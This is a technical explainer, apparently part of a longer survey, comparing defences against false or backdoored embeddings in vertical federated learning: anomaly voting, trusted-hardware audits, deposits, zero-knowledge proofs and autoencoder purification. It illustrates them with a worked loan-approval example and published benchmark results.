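A false embedding can look normal by itself and still be inconsistent with the embeddings the other agents send. *VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) tests for such inconsistencies with a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. The server trains it on the embeddings from the last round of joint training, alternating between predicting an agent's embedding from all the others and predicting it from only one other.

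At prediction time, the server uses each agent's embedding to predict every other agent's. If $\hat h_{j \to i}$ is the prediction of agent $i$'s embedding from agent $j$'s, the anomaly score is

$$s_{j \to i} = \|\hat h_{j \to i} - h_i\|_2$$

Agent $i$ receives a vote against it whenever this score exceeds $\mu_i + \rho\,\sigma_i$, where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of agent $i$'s scores on the training embeddings, and $\rho$ is 2 or 2.5. The server flags any agent that has votes from more than half of all agents. It removes the flagged embeddings, and the autoencoder rebuilds the whole joint embedding from the rest. The top model uses this rebuilt version, in which even the honest embeddings are approximations.

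Suppose the autoencoder has learned that the three numbers in the loan model are usually similar, and that a vote requires a difference of more than 3. If the agents send $(-1,-1,5)$, agent 3 receives two votes and agents 1 and 2 receive one each. Two is more than half of three, so the server replaces the 5 with about $-1$ and refuses the loan. But the same procedure gives the applicant at $(-5, 1, 1)$ a loan, because agents 2 and 3 outvote the only agent that knows about the default.

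Cho and colleagues tested VFLIP on two backdoors, VILLAIN and BadVFL, which plants its trigger in the attacker's raw data. They report that VFLIP reduced the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 7.57%. These are the results for VILLAIN with one attacker among four agents, when the attacker knew the training labels:

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, VFLIP | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, VFLIP |
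|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 75.5% | 73.9% |
| CINIC-10 | 100.0% | 2.3% | 62.4% | 61.1% |
| ImageNette | 97.4% | 1.9% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| NUS-WIDE | 100.0% | 6.3% | 82.4% | 80.5% |
| Bank Marketing | 100.0% | 9.4% | 93.7% | 90.9% |

The accuracy columns cover honest samples, so this loss occurs even when nobody attacks. A bank that lost 2.8 percentage points, as on the Bank Marketing data, would make about 280 more mistakes in every 10,000 decisions. With three attackers among eight agents, VFLIP still held the average attack success rate to between 3% and 17%, depending on the dataset, but accuracy fell by 3 to 5.5 points.

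VFLIP relies on a mismatch that backdoors create. The trigger accompanies honest embeddings of the target class in training, but those of other classes at prediction time. A false embedding sent after honest training can create a similar mismatch, so VFLIP might work against it too, but Cho and colleagues tested only backdoors. They tried an attacker who knew about VFLIP and tampered with its autoencoder's training data, which helped the attacker only slightly and greatly weakened the backdoor. They did not try an attacker who trains honestly and then chooses its embeddings to evade VFLIP.

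The voting rule also needs several honest agents whose data are related. With eight agents, the server needs five votes to flag one. If three are attackers who don't contradict one another, all five honest agents must vote against an attacker for the server to flag it.

With only two agents, the published rule can never flag anyone, because it requires more than one vote and each agent can receive at most one. Lowering the requirement to one vote wouldn't reveal who lied, since two conflicting embeddings may each count against the other. A bank that supplies one of the embeddings knows its own is honest and could blame its partner for every conflict. But the bank pays its partner for information it doesn't have, so this could penalize the most useful embeddings, which are often the ones the bank's own data did not predict.

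### An attack that detectors missed

Huang and colleagues tested three detectors, including VFLIP, against their distance-penalised attack, which cut accuracy by an average of 34.49 percentage points. Half of the embeddings in the test were false. On average, 52.53% of the embeddings that the detectors flagged were false, so the detectors did barely better than flagging at random.

This result is weaker evidence against VFLIP than against detectors in general. The test had two parties, and VFLIP's published voting rule could not have flagged any false embeddings in that setting. VFLIP found 28% to 34% of them, so the researchers presumably adapted it. The result doesn't show how VFLIP would perform with more agents.

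### Auditing the computation

An audit checks how an agent produced its embedding, so it can expose a false one that looks normal. *Aegis* (2021) applied this idea to vertical learning by placing a verification system at a network gateway that the participants could not access. *A Survey on Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) still found no uniform solution.

Huang and colleagues' audit uses a trusted execution environment on the agent's machine. To stop the agent from loading a false record or model into it, the audit relies on hashes, short fingerprints that change if any part of the data changes. The system also has a coordinator, a third party that normally joins the embeddings. The audit works as follows:

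1. Before training, a program in the trusted environment computes a hash of the agent's data and encrypts it so that the agent cannot alter it.
2. After training, the agent puts the first layers of its bottom model in the trusted environment and sends the later layers to the coordinator, which has faster hardware. The bank checks the model's accuracy on validation samples, and the environment stores a hash of the approved model.
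3. When the bank requests predictions, the agent computes all the embeddings on its ordinary hardware. Meanwhile, the bank secretly sends the trusted environment the identifiers of a random sample of the same customers.
4. For these customers, the environment checks the records and the model against the stored hashes and runs the first layers. The coordinator runs the rest.
5. The bank compares the results with what the agent sent. A mismatch shows that the agent tampered with its computation.

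The coordinator could try to reconstruct private records from the output of the first layers, so the agent adds noise it learned during training. The noise reduced the similarity between real and reconstructed records by an average of 72.9%, while accuracy fell by 0.51 percentage points.

### What random sampling guarantees

Suppose the bank requests $N$ predictions and audits a share $W$ of them, while the agent falsifies a share $K$. The probability that the sample contains at least one false embedding is

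$$P = 1 - \binom{N-KN}{WN} \bigg/ \binom{N}{WN}$$

The fraction is the probability that the sample contains none of the falsified predictions. If an agent falsifies 100 of 1,000 predictions and the bank audits 50, the bank has a 99.6% chance of catching the agent. The chance drops to 40% if the agent falsifies ten predictions and to 5% if it falsifies one.

Huang and colleagues choose $W$ so that the trusted computation finishes at the same time as the ordinary one. In their tests, the two running times differed by only 0.56% on average. This allows the bank to audit many more predictions when the bottom model is small:

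| Dataset | Share audited | Falsified share for 99.99% detection, by the formula | Same threshold, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 34.4% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| Credit-card fraud | 39.6% | 0.011% | 0.010% |
| Medical images | 0.42% | 11.7% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.35% | 16.2% | 11.2% |

The paper's main guarantee is a 99.99% chance of detection once the agent falsifies more than 5.4% of its embeddings. The 5.4% is the average of the last column and isn't the threshold for any of the four datasets. The formula is exact for a random sample, so the measured thresholds are probably lower because the number of trials was limited. A bank should therefore rely on the formula.

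The audit is much more likely to catch an agent that spoils many predictions than one that sells a single approval. The chance of catching one false embedding equals the share audited, about 40% on the fraud data and 0.35% on CIFAR-10. If the audit succeeds, the bank learns that its partner is dishonest and can end the arrangement and reclaim its fees. The audit doesn't correct the false predictions outside the sample.

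The guarantee also assumes that the coordinator doesn't collude with the agent, since a colluding coordinator could forge the trusted results. Huang and colleagues suggest comparing results from several independent coordinators, but they have not built such a system.

### Deposits and rounding errors

A penalty can deter cheating even when the chance of detection is small. *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) requires each participant in horizontal federated learning to pay a deposit, which it loses if it fails an audit. Each participant commits to its data and results before it learns which training steps the auditors will check. The auditors then repeat those steps using secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties calculate on data none of them can see.

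In their example, a participant skips 100 of its 1,000 rounds. Cutting the audit rate from 10% to 1% raises the required deposit by only 59%, because the auditors still have 100 chances to catch it. If an agent falsifies only one embedding, the auditors have one chance to catch it, so the same cut would raise the required deposit tenfold. To deter an agent from taking a €1,000 bribe at an audit rate of 1%, the deposit would have to exceed €100,000.

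The same calculation rarely gives exactly the same result on different hardware. Huang and colleagues report no false alarms from this, but Su and colleagues had to learn a tolerance from honest training steps. Their audit of a language model wrongly rejected up to 32.4% of honest results when they used 20 steps to learn the tolerance, and none when they used 100. A tolerance lets an attacker make small changes without being detected, although none of the attacks they tested succeeded within theirs.

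### Proving each embedding

A zero-knowledge proof could let the bank check every embedding without trusted hardware. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain how such proofs work for neural networks in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The agent, as the prover, rewrites its calculation as a set of equations and commits to the values in them by publishing a short fingerprint that it cannot later change. It then answers random challenges, which it would almost certainly fail if the calculation were false. The bank learns that the equations hold but does not learn the private values. The proof must also tie the calculation to the approved model and to a particular record, or the agent could give a valid proof for a different model.

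Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one is slow. In *zkComposer* (2026), a language model's response took 94.55 milliseconds to generate and 147.7 seconds to prove. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), proofs for the largest AI models still need research and development, and none of the four vendors it covers sells them.

Bottom models are far smaller. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that proving one image classification by VGG-16, a network with 15 million parameters, took 88.3 seconds with an early system and 2.2 seconds with a newer one. Huang and colleagues used the same type of network for CIFAR-10. A delay of 2.2 seconds is acceptable for a loan application but may be too long for a card payment. At that speed, proving the classifications of all 15,000 images in their CIFAR-10 test one after another would take more than nine hours, so they have good reason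 to reject proofs for busy services.

Existing proof systems for split models cover only part of what the bank needs. In *Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs*, Alaa, González Ferreiro and colleagues (2025) attach proofs to the messages between client and server, but their equations cover a simple update of numbers where the network is split, not the layers that produce an embedding. They also assume that a trusted outside party generates the proofs.

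*ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025) makes clients prove that they checked their own part of the model for backdoors. This method kept attack success below 6% and added less than ten seconds for a client-side model with a million parameters. The proof covers training, so an agent could pass it and still send a false embedding at prediction time.

### When the record itself is false

An agent can pass any of these audits by running the correct model on a false record. Huang and colleagues reply that the agent must commit to its data before it knows which customers the bank will ask about. If it falsified many records, the joint model would be less accurate and the bank would refuse to work with the agent.

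That argument is convincing for widespread falsification but not for falsifying a few records, which would hardly affect accuracy. New customers are also a problem because their records don't exist when the trusted environment computes the first hash. Someone has to add them later, when the agent may already know who has paid for a favourable decision.

An audit still limits how much an agent can change a prediction with a false record, because to pass, the agent must send an embedding that some record would produce. In the loan model, even a perfect payment record would not get the applicant at $(-1,-1,-1)$ approved.

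Su and colleagues explicitly exclude false data from the scope of their audit. Lee, Heiss and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning*, extend verification to the source of the data, using certified devices and proofs that the data are authentic. For loans, a stock exchange could certify a customer's holdings before the financial-technology firm receives them. For a phone, the accelerometer could sign each reading so that malicious software could not alter it undetected. But if somebody shook the phone while its owner was sitting, the accelerometer could still produce a correctly signed reading that suggests the owner is walking.

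## Recovering the honest embeddings from corrupted ones

A bank that rejects a false embedding still has to decide whether to lend. With purification, the server estimates the joint embedding that the agents would have sent if all had been honest, and runs the top model on that estimate. Liu and colleagues proposed this in *RVFR* in 2021 and developed it further in *CoPur* a year later. These two methods don't have to identify the malicious agent, whereas VFLIP first flags the false embeddings and then rebuilds the joint embedding without them.

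### Two assumptions about honest and false embeddings

Both methods treat the received joint embedding as a sum:

$$h = l + e$$

Here $l$ is the honest joint embedding and $e$ is the perturbation. The server has only $h$, which can be split into $l$ and $e$ in infinitely many ways, so recovering $l$ requires an assumption about each.

The first assumption is that honest joint embeddings lie on or near a surface with fewer dimensions than the embedding space. This is plausible because the agents' data describe the same customer and are therefore related. The server learns the surface by training an autoencoder, with encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, on honest embeddings. A vector $l$ is on the surface if the autoencoder reproduces it exactly, meaning $D(E(l)) = l$.

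The second assumption is that $e$ is block-sparse. Each agent supplies one block of the joint embedding, and $e$ is zero in every block from an honest agent. In the few remaining blocks, it can be arbitrarily large.

The three-agent loan model satisfies the first assumption if all three agents hold the same credit history. Every honest joint embedding then has the form $(t, t, t)$, and these vectors form a line in three-dimensional space. Suppose an applicant's honest embedding is $(-1,-1,-1)$ but agent 3 sends 10. The server receives $(-1,-1,10)$, and the perturbation is $(0,0,11)$.

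### Why projection is not enough

The simplest way to use the surface is manifold projection. The server passes the received vector through the autoencoder once and gives the output, $D(E(h))$, to the top model. If the surface is flat and the columns of a matrix $U$ span it, the ideal output is the nearest point on the surface, which is $P_U h$ with $P_U = U(U^TU)^{-1}U^T$. Since $l$ is already on the surface, projection leaves it unchanged:

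$$P_U h = l + P_U e$$

The error is $P_U e$, so doubling the perturbation doubles the error. Liu and colleagues point out that even a server that knows the surface perfectly makes this error, unless the perturbation is perpendicular to the surface.

In the loan model, the nearest point on the line is the mean repeated three times. The mean of $-1$, $-1$ and 10 is $8/3$, so the projected vector is $(8/3, 8/3, 8/3)$. Its score is 8 and the bank approves the loan. The score without a defence is also 8, so projection has only spread the error introduced by agent 3 evenly across all three agents.

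### What CoPur minimises

*CoPur* also uses the second assumption. Ideally, the server would choose the point on the surface that disagrees with as few agents as possible:

$$\min_{l} \sum_{i \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\{[h-l]_i \neq 0\} \quad \text{subject to } D(E(l)) = l$$

$\Omega$ is the set of agents that sent something, and $[h-l]_i$ is the part of the difference that belongs to agent $i$. For $(-1,-1,10)$, the point $(-1,-1,-1)$ disagrees with one agent and $(10,10,10)$ with two, while every other point on the line disagrees with all three. Counting disagreements leads to an NP-hard problem, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. *CoPur* therefore adds up the distances instead:

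$$\min_{l} \sum_{i \in \Omega} \|[h-l]_i\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } D(E(l)) = l$$

In the loan model, this means choosing $t$ to minimise $2|t+1| + |t-10|$. Raising $t$ by 1 from $-1$ moves it 1 further from each of the two honest agents' values and 1 closer to agent 3's, so the total rises by 1. The minimum is at the median, $t=-1$. The bank therefore refuses the loan, and would still refuse it if agent 3 sent a million. But projection minimises the sum of the squared distances, so a more distant value shifts the result more.

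A real autoencoder reproduces honest embeddings only approximately, so *CoPur* lets $l$ lie slightly off the surface:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \|[D(E(l)) - l]_i\|_2 \le \delta$$

According to *Supplemental Material for CoPur*, the server first searches along the surface with up to 100 steps of gradient descent. It then takes about ten more steps in which it may leave the surface, with a high penalty for doing so. Testing one sample takes a few seconds, which is fast enough for a loan application but probably too slow for a card purchase.

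### When recovery is guaranteed

Liu and colleagues prove that the server can recover the honest embedding exactly if honest embeddings differ from one another in enough agents' blocks. Let $v$ be the difference between any two distinct vectors that the decoder can produce. Divide the agents in $\Omega$ into a group $\bar S$ of $q$ agents, fewer than half, and a group $S$ with all the others. The condition is that, for every such $v$ and every such division,

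$$\sum_{i \in S} \|v_i\|_2 > \sum_{i \in \bar S} \|v_i\|_2$$

If this condition holds and the autoencoder reproduces the honest embedding exactly, then that embedding is the only solution to *CoPur*'s problem, whichever $q$ agents the attacker controls and whatever they send. In the loan model, $v$ has the form $(d,d,d)$. With one attacker, the condition is $2|d| > |d|$, which is true. With two attackers, it is $|d| > 2|d|$, which is false, and two colluding agents that both send 10 would get the loan approved.

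The theorem for approximate recovery allows the autoencoder an error of up to $\delta$ on the honest embedding. It requires the left side of the condition to exceed the right by more than $2\delta$ for every $v$ longer than some $\Delta$. The solution $\hat l$ then satisfies

$$\|D(E(\hat l)) - D(E(l^*))\|_2 \le \Delta$$

where $l^*$ is the honest embedding. For example, suppose an applicant's honest embedding is $(-1.1,-1,-0.9)$, which the autoencoder turns into $(-1,-1,-1)$. The error $\delta$ is 0.2, so with one attacker the condition holds whenever $|d|$ is above 0.4. Each recovered number is then between $-1.4$ and $-0.6$, and the bank refuses the loan. An applicant whose numbers are within 0.4 of zero has no such guarantee. In Liu and colleagues' preprint, this second theorem covers only one fixed set of corrupted agents, while the version published at NeurIPS in 2022 covers any set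 of $q$.

Both theorems describe the best solution to the minimisation problem, but gradient descent can stop at a worse one if the objective isn't convex. The second theorem guarantees only that the recovered embedding is close to the honest one, and a small error can still change the prediction. Liu and colleagues suggest preventing this by making the top model insensitive to changes smaller than $\Delta$. This step changed their measured accuracy by less than about 1%, so they left it out of the reported results.

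### Two agents, and agents with independent information

When two agents contradict each other, no method can recover the honest embedding without further information. If the server receives $(-1, 10)$, the customer could be at $-1$ with a dishonest agent 2, or at 10 with a dishonest agent 1. Minimizing the total distance from $t$ to the two numbers gives no unique solution, because the total is 11 for every $t$ between $-1$ and 10. Counting disagreements does not help either, because $-1$ and 10 each contradict one agent. If the bank supplies the first number and trusts it, it always recovers $-1$, but it could have done that without a partner.

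Recovery depends on redundancy between the agents' data as much as on the number of agents. Suppose agents 1 and 2 share a credit history but agent 3 holds unrelated information, so that honest embeddings have the form $(t, t, u)$. The vector $(-1,-1,10)$ is already on the surface, so purification returns it unchanged. Agent 3's corruption cannot be undone, because the other agents' embeddings contain no information about $u$.

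Suppose the honest embeddings of two possible customers differ in only two blocks. An attacker who controls one of these blocks can replace it with the other customer's block. The server then receives a vector that differs from each customer's honest embeddings in one block, so it cannot tell which customer is real. By the same argument, to withstand any $q$ attackers among $M$ agents, the embeddings of any $M - 2q$ agents must determine the other agents' embeddings.

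This is a demanding requirement for *CoPur*'s own photo experiment on NUS-WIDE. Two of its four agents hold image features and the other two hold text tags, so withstanding any single attacker would require the images to determine the text embeddings exactly. Each agent sends 60 numbers, and the autoencoder compresses all 240 into 150, but two agents' 120 numbers cannot determine 150 that vary independently. Unless the learned surface has far fewer dimensions than the autoencoder allows, the exact guarantee cannot cover every choice of corrupted agent, though it might hold for one particular agent. *Supplemental Material for CoPur* says it is hard to calculate how many attackers the method can withstand, except in extreme cases such as when all agents send the same embedding.

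A company usually joins a vertical system because it knows something its partners don't, and purification is least able to protect this information. Like VFLIP, purification can also erase it when nobody is attacking. If the autoencoder has learned that the three numbers in the loan model are always equal, it changes the embeddings of the applicant with the recent default from $(-5,1,1)$ to $(1,1,1)$, and the applicant gets the loan. A larger surface that includes such applicants would prevent this mistake but would also leave more false embeddings uncorrected.

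### Learning the surface from poisoned data

*CoPur* needs clean training data to learn the surface. In *RVFR*, Liu and colleagues allow for companies that may also have poisoned the training data, so they have to recover the surface itself from that data.

A single poisoned sample can ruin an ordinary autoencoder. Suppose the server has stored four honest joint embeddings, $(1,1,1)$, $(-1,-1,-1)$, $(2,2,2)$ and $(-2,-2,-2)$, and one poisoned one, $(-1,-1,10)$. A linear autoencoder that compresses each vector to one number finds the line through zero with the smallest total squared error. The line through the honest embeddings has an error of 80.7, all of it from the poisoned sample. The line of vectors $(0,0,u)$ has an error of 22, so the autoencoder learns to keep agent 3's embedding and discard the other two.

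*RVFR*'s robust autoencoder adds up distances without squaring them, much as purification does. It collects the training embeddings in a matrix $H$ with one column per sample and solves

$$\min \; \|E(L)\|_{2,1} + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{n} \|c_j\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } H = L + C, \; L = D(E(L))$$

where $L$ holds the honest embeddings and the columns $c_j$ of $C$ hold the corruption in each sample. The second term lets the autoencoder give up on a few samples entirely, provided that most columns of $C$ are zero. The first term adds up the sizes of the rows of the compressed data, which encourages the encoder to use few dimensions. In the example, leaving this first term aside, the honest line has a total distance of 8.98. A line straight through the poisoned sample has a total distance of 9.24, and any line between the two does worse than the honest one, so the autoencoder keeps the honest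 line.

Training has four stages. The server first trains with each agent separately, using a temporary top model, so that a malicious agent cannot influence the others' bottom models. It then learns the surface, purifies every training embedding, and trains its final top model on the purified embeddings. The server can find the surface because few samples are poisoned, and it can repair the poisoned samples because few agents are malicious.

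The guarantee for the second stage covers only flat surfaces and linear autoencoders. It also requires the poisoned share $\beta$ of the samples to be small:

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} \le \frac{9}{121\,\mu r}$$

Here $r$ is the number of dimensions of the surface. The quantity $\mu$ is at least 1 and grows when only a few samples define one of the dimensions. Even with $\mu = 1$, the server can tolerate 6.9% poisoned samples if the surface is a line, but only 0.74% if it has ten dimensions. VILLAIN's attacker altered 1% of its training embeddings, which the guarantee would cover only if the surface had at most seven dimensions.

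*RVFR*'s purification guarantee also requires more than half of the agents to be honest. In its two-agent experiment, one agent was malicious, so the guarantee does not cover the good result against the backdoor there.

### Tests against other defences

Liu and colleagues compared *CoPur* with projection and three other types of defence. In randomised smoothing, the server adds random noise to the joint embedding 1,000 times and takes a majority vote of the predictions. One version adds noise only to the corrupted block, which a real server couldn't identify. In randomised ablation, the server votes over predictions from random subsets of the agents. In adversarial training, the top model learns from attacked embeddings with their correct labels, and a block-wise version attacks one random agent at a time.

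The table shows robust accuracy with one malicious agent. In the targeted attack, the agent follows the top model's gradients without a limit on size. In the flipping attack, it multiplies its honest embedding by $-10$. ExtraSensory is the phone and watch dataset.

| Defence | NUS-WIDE, targeted | NUS-WIDE, flipping | ExtraSensory, targeted | ExtraSensory, flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 68.4% | 40.4% | 69.6% |
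| Manifold projection | 81.3% | 64.3% | 53.6% | 75.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 41.8% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 70.4% |
| Smoothing, corrupted block known | 48.7% | 70.8% | 42.0% | 70.2% |
| Randomised ablation | 65.3% | 77.2% | 59.6% | 69.7% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0% | 80.8% | 19.8% | 78.9% |
| Block-wise adversarial training | 7.3% | 80.8% | 0.0% | 71.1% |
| *CoPur* | 83.7% | 82.1% | 79.0% | 82.6% |

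*CoPur* had the highest average in all four columns, but its lead was often small. On the photos, it beat projection by only 2.4 points against the targeted attack, and it beat adversarial training by only 1.3 points against flipping. Its lead was clearest against the targeted attack on the phone data, where projection averaged 53.6% with a spread of 35.7 points, compared with a spread of 5 points for *CoPur*. Projection seems to have worked in some of those runs and failed badly in others.

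Smoothing fails because the noise is small compared with the perturbation. If the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each number in $(-1,-1,10)$, the score stays close to 8 and almost every vote is for approval. Noise large enough to hide the 10 would also hide the two honest numbers.

The result of ablation depends on how many subsets include the attacker. On the photos, the server used two of the four agents at a time, so the attacker was in half of all pairs. Using one agent at a time would reduce the attacker's share of the votes to a quarter, but each honest vote would be based on much less data. The server also has to know roughly how many agents are corrupt to choose a good subset size.

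Adversarial training worked well against flipping but very badly against the targeted attack. Flipping does not depend on the model, so the server can prepare for it. The targeted attacker computes a new perturbation for the model it is attacking, and because the perturbation can be any size, the attacker can usually find one that the model has not learned to resist.

*CoPur* did not reduce accuracy when nobody attacked. On the phone data it reached 85.7%, compared with 83.5% for the undefended system, perhaps because the autoencoder also removes ordinary sensor noise. It remained accurate when three of the ten agents flipped their embeddings, but its accuracy fell noticeably with four, still fewer than half of the agents.

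Missing embeddings also weaken *CoPur*. On the photos, when one image agent sent nothing while a text agent carried out the targeted attack, its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 71.8%. Projection reached 70.7%, a difference within the spread of the results.

### Projection and the size of the perturbation

Projection did much better in a test by Yao and colleagues, who added several defences to their FashionMNIST system. With $\beta$ at 0.1, which limits each change to 10% of the embedding's range, projection cut the success of an untargeted attack by 35% to 72%. Randomised smoothing with 100 votes and dropout at a rate of 0.3 made only a marginal difference. With $\beta$ at 0.3, all three defences weakened a targeted attack, but even projection, the strongest, did not stop every attack.

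The size of the perturbation explains much of the difference from *CoPur*'s flipping test. If an agent's honest numbers range from 0 to 2, Yao and colleagues' attacker can change each one by 0.2. Flipping with an amplification factor of 10 turns a 2 into $-20$, a change of 22. Projection removes the part of a perturbation that points away from the surface but leaves the part along it. When the perturbation is small, the remaining part is often too small to change the prediction.

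A different top model for the loan example shows both effects. Suppose the server has learned the score

$$s = h_1 - 3h_2 + 5h_3$$

For honest vectors $(t,t,t)$ this is still $3t$, so the bank makes the same decisions as before, but the score is now very sensitive to the number agent 3 sends. For an applicant at $(-0.5,-0.5,-0.5)$, agent 3 can send $-0.1$, which raises the score from $-1.5$ to $0.5$ and gets the loan approved. Projection replaces all three numbers with their mean, $-0.37$, so the score is $-1.1$ and the bank refuses the loan. But if agent 3 sends $2$, the mean is $0.33$ and the bank approves the loan despite the projection. Purification recovers $-0.5$ in both cases.

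The two studies differ in their attacks as well as in size. Yao and colleagues' attacker queried the server while the defence was running, so its search could adapt to the projection. For the phone data, Liu and colleagues tuned their targeted attack to defeat the undefended model. An attack that accounts for purification could do more damage than they report in their table.

### False embeddings that lie on the surface

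An attacker can get past purification by sending something that an honest agent might have sent. Suppose the autoencoder has learned that agents 1 and 2 always agree and that agent 3's number differs from theirs by at most 2. For the applicant at $(-0.5,-0.5,-0.5)$, agent 3 can send 1.5. The joint embedding is on the surface, so purification doesn't change it, the score is 0.5 and the bank approves the loan. If agent 3 sends 10 instead, purification replaces it with 1.5, and the bank still approves the loan.

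In this example, purification works like clipping, but with limits that depend on the other agents' evidence. For an applicant at $(-1,-1,-1)$, it would reduce any large value to 1, and the bank would refuse the loan. The attacker can no longer overrule strong evidence from the honest agents, but it can still decide close cases. The number of close cases depends on how much independent information the attacker's agent normally supplies.

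Cho, Han and colleagues (2024), in *RIP*, tested *CoPur* against LR-BA, an attack of this kind that starts after honest training. The attacker uses a few labelled samples to train a classifier on its own embeddings, then averages the embeddings that the classifier confidently assigns to the target label. It adjusts this average until the classifier predicts the label more confidently. *CoPur* was vulnerable to LR-BA in most of their test scenarios. They attribute this to false embeddings that lie within the learned surface.

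*RIP* applies VFLIP's method to attacks that occur after honest training. The tests used three image datasets and two financial ones, with one attacker among four agents or several among eight. With a single attacker, *RIP* increased robust accuracy by an average factor of 18 over an undefended system. For the factor to be this large, the undefended accuracy must often have been close to zero, so the factor alone doesn't show how many predictions were correct.

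*RIP* appears to do better than *CoPur* here because it checks whether an embedding is likely given the others, not just whether the combination is possible. Like VFLIP, it needs related data and an honest majority. LR-BA was not designed to evade *RIP*, so an attacker who knew about the check might do better by choosing the strongest embedding that still passes.

The "triggerless" attack by Liu, Lou and colleagues, which sends an amplified average embedding of the target class, would also be a useful test for purification. On MNIST, its success rate fell only from 94.0% with four agents supplying features to 70.8% with 28. Purification should remove most of the benefit of amplification in such a system, because the researchers divided the pixels at random, so neighbouring pixels often belong to different agents and the honest agents' data are highly redundant. The unamplified average would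 be harder to remove but would also have less influence among so many agents.

### Sending probabilities instead of embeddings

*Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani et al., 2025) avoids unlimited perturbations by changing what the agents send. It criticises *CoPur* as vulnerable to stronger attacks and very sensitive to the size of its inputs. The second criticism seems to conflict with *CoPur*'s theorems, which hold for perturbations of any size. This may be because the theorems assume the server finds the best solution, which a limited number of gradient steps may not reach when a huge false embedding makes the search start far away.

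In their system, each agent has a complete classifier and sends a probability for every label. The probabilities must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so an attacker cannot send an extreme value. Unlike embeddings, they are also comparable between agents, so the server can use the trimmed mean from horizontal learning. It then passes the result to a neural network that ignores the order of the agents. The network trains on simulated attacks, and ignoring the order reduces the number of cases it has to learn. With four attackers among 17 agents, there are 2,380 sets of attackers, compared with 57,120 ordered choices.

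| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 46.0% | 47.4% | 76.4% |
| With trimmed mean | 47.0% | 67.0% | 76.7% |
| With adversarial training | 48.6% | 65.1% | 76.7% |
| With both | 51.4% | 68.0% | 77.5% |

These are the lowest accuracies across five attacks, with four of 17 agents malicious. Adversarial training helped on all three datasets, whereas it failed against *CoPur*'s targeted attack. Dhasade and colleagues attribute its greater reliability in their setting to the limited range of the inputs. Training cannot cover every possible attack, but it no longer has to account for numbers of any size.

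They also prove when a trimmed mean alone, without the neural network, gives the same label as the average of all the honest probabilities. The gap between the two most likely labels must be large compared with the agents' disagreement, measured as a standard deviation. By their formula, with four attackers among 17 agents, the gap must be at least 5.6 times the disagreement. If the agents' probabilities for a label typically differ from the average by 0.1, the leading label must be ahead by 0.56. Agents that hold different features of the same customer may disagree by much more than this, in which case the guarantee would cover few of their predictions.

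The method suits vertical learning only if each agent can predict the label fairly well from its own features. The agents also need the server's help with training, because only the server has the labels. The separate training in *RVFR*'s first stage could provide this help, since the server's temporary model already turns one agent's embedding into a prediction.

In the loan model, replacing the plain average of the agents' approval probabilities with a trimmed mean would prevent one wrong approval but cause another. For the applicant at $(-1,-1,-1)$, each honest agent would send a probability of 27%. If agent 3 sends 100% instead, the plain average is 51% and the bank approves the loan. The trimmed mean is 27%, so the bank refuses it. For the applicant at $(-5,1,1)$, the honest probabilities are 0.7%, 73% and 73%. The plain average is 49%, so the bank would rightly refuse the loan. The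 trimmed mean is 73%, so the bank would wrongly approve it. Trimming the embeddings themselves would lead to the same mistake.
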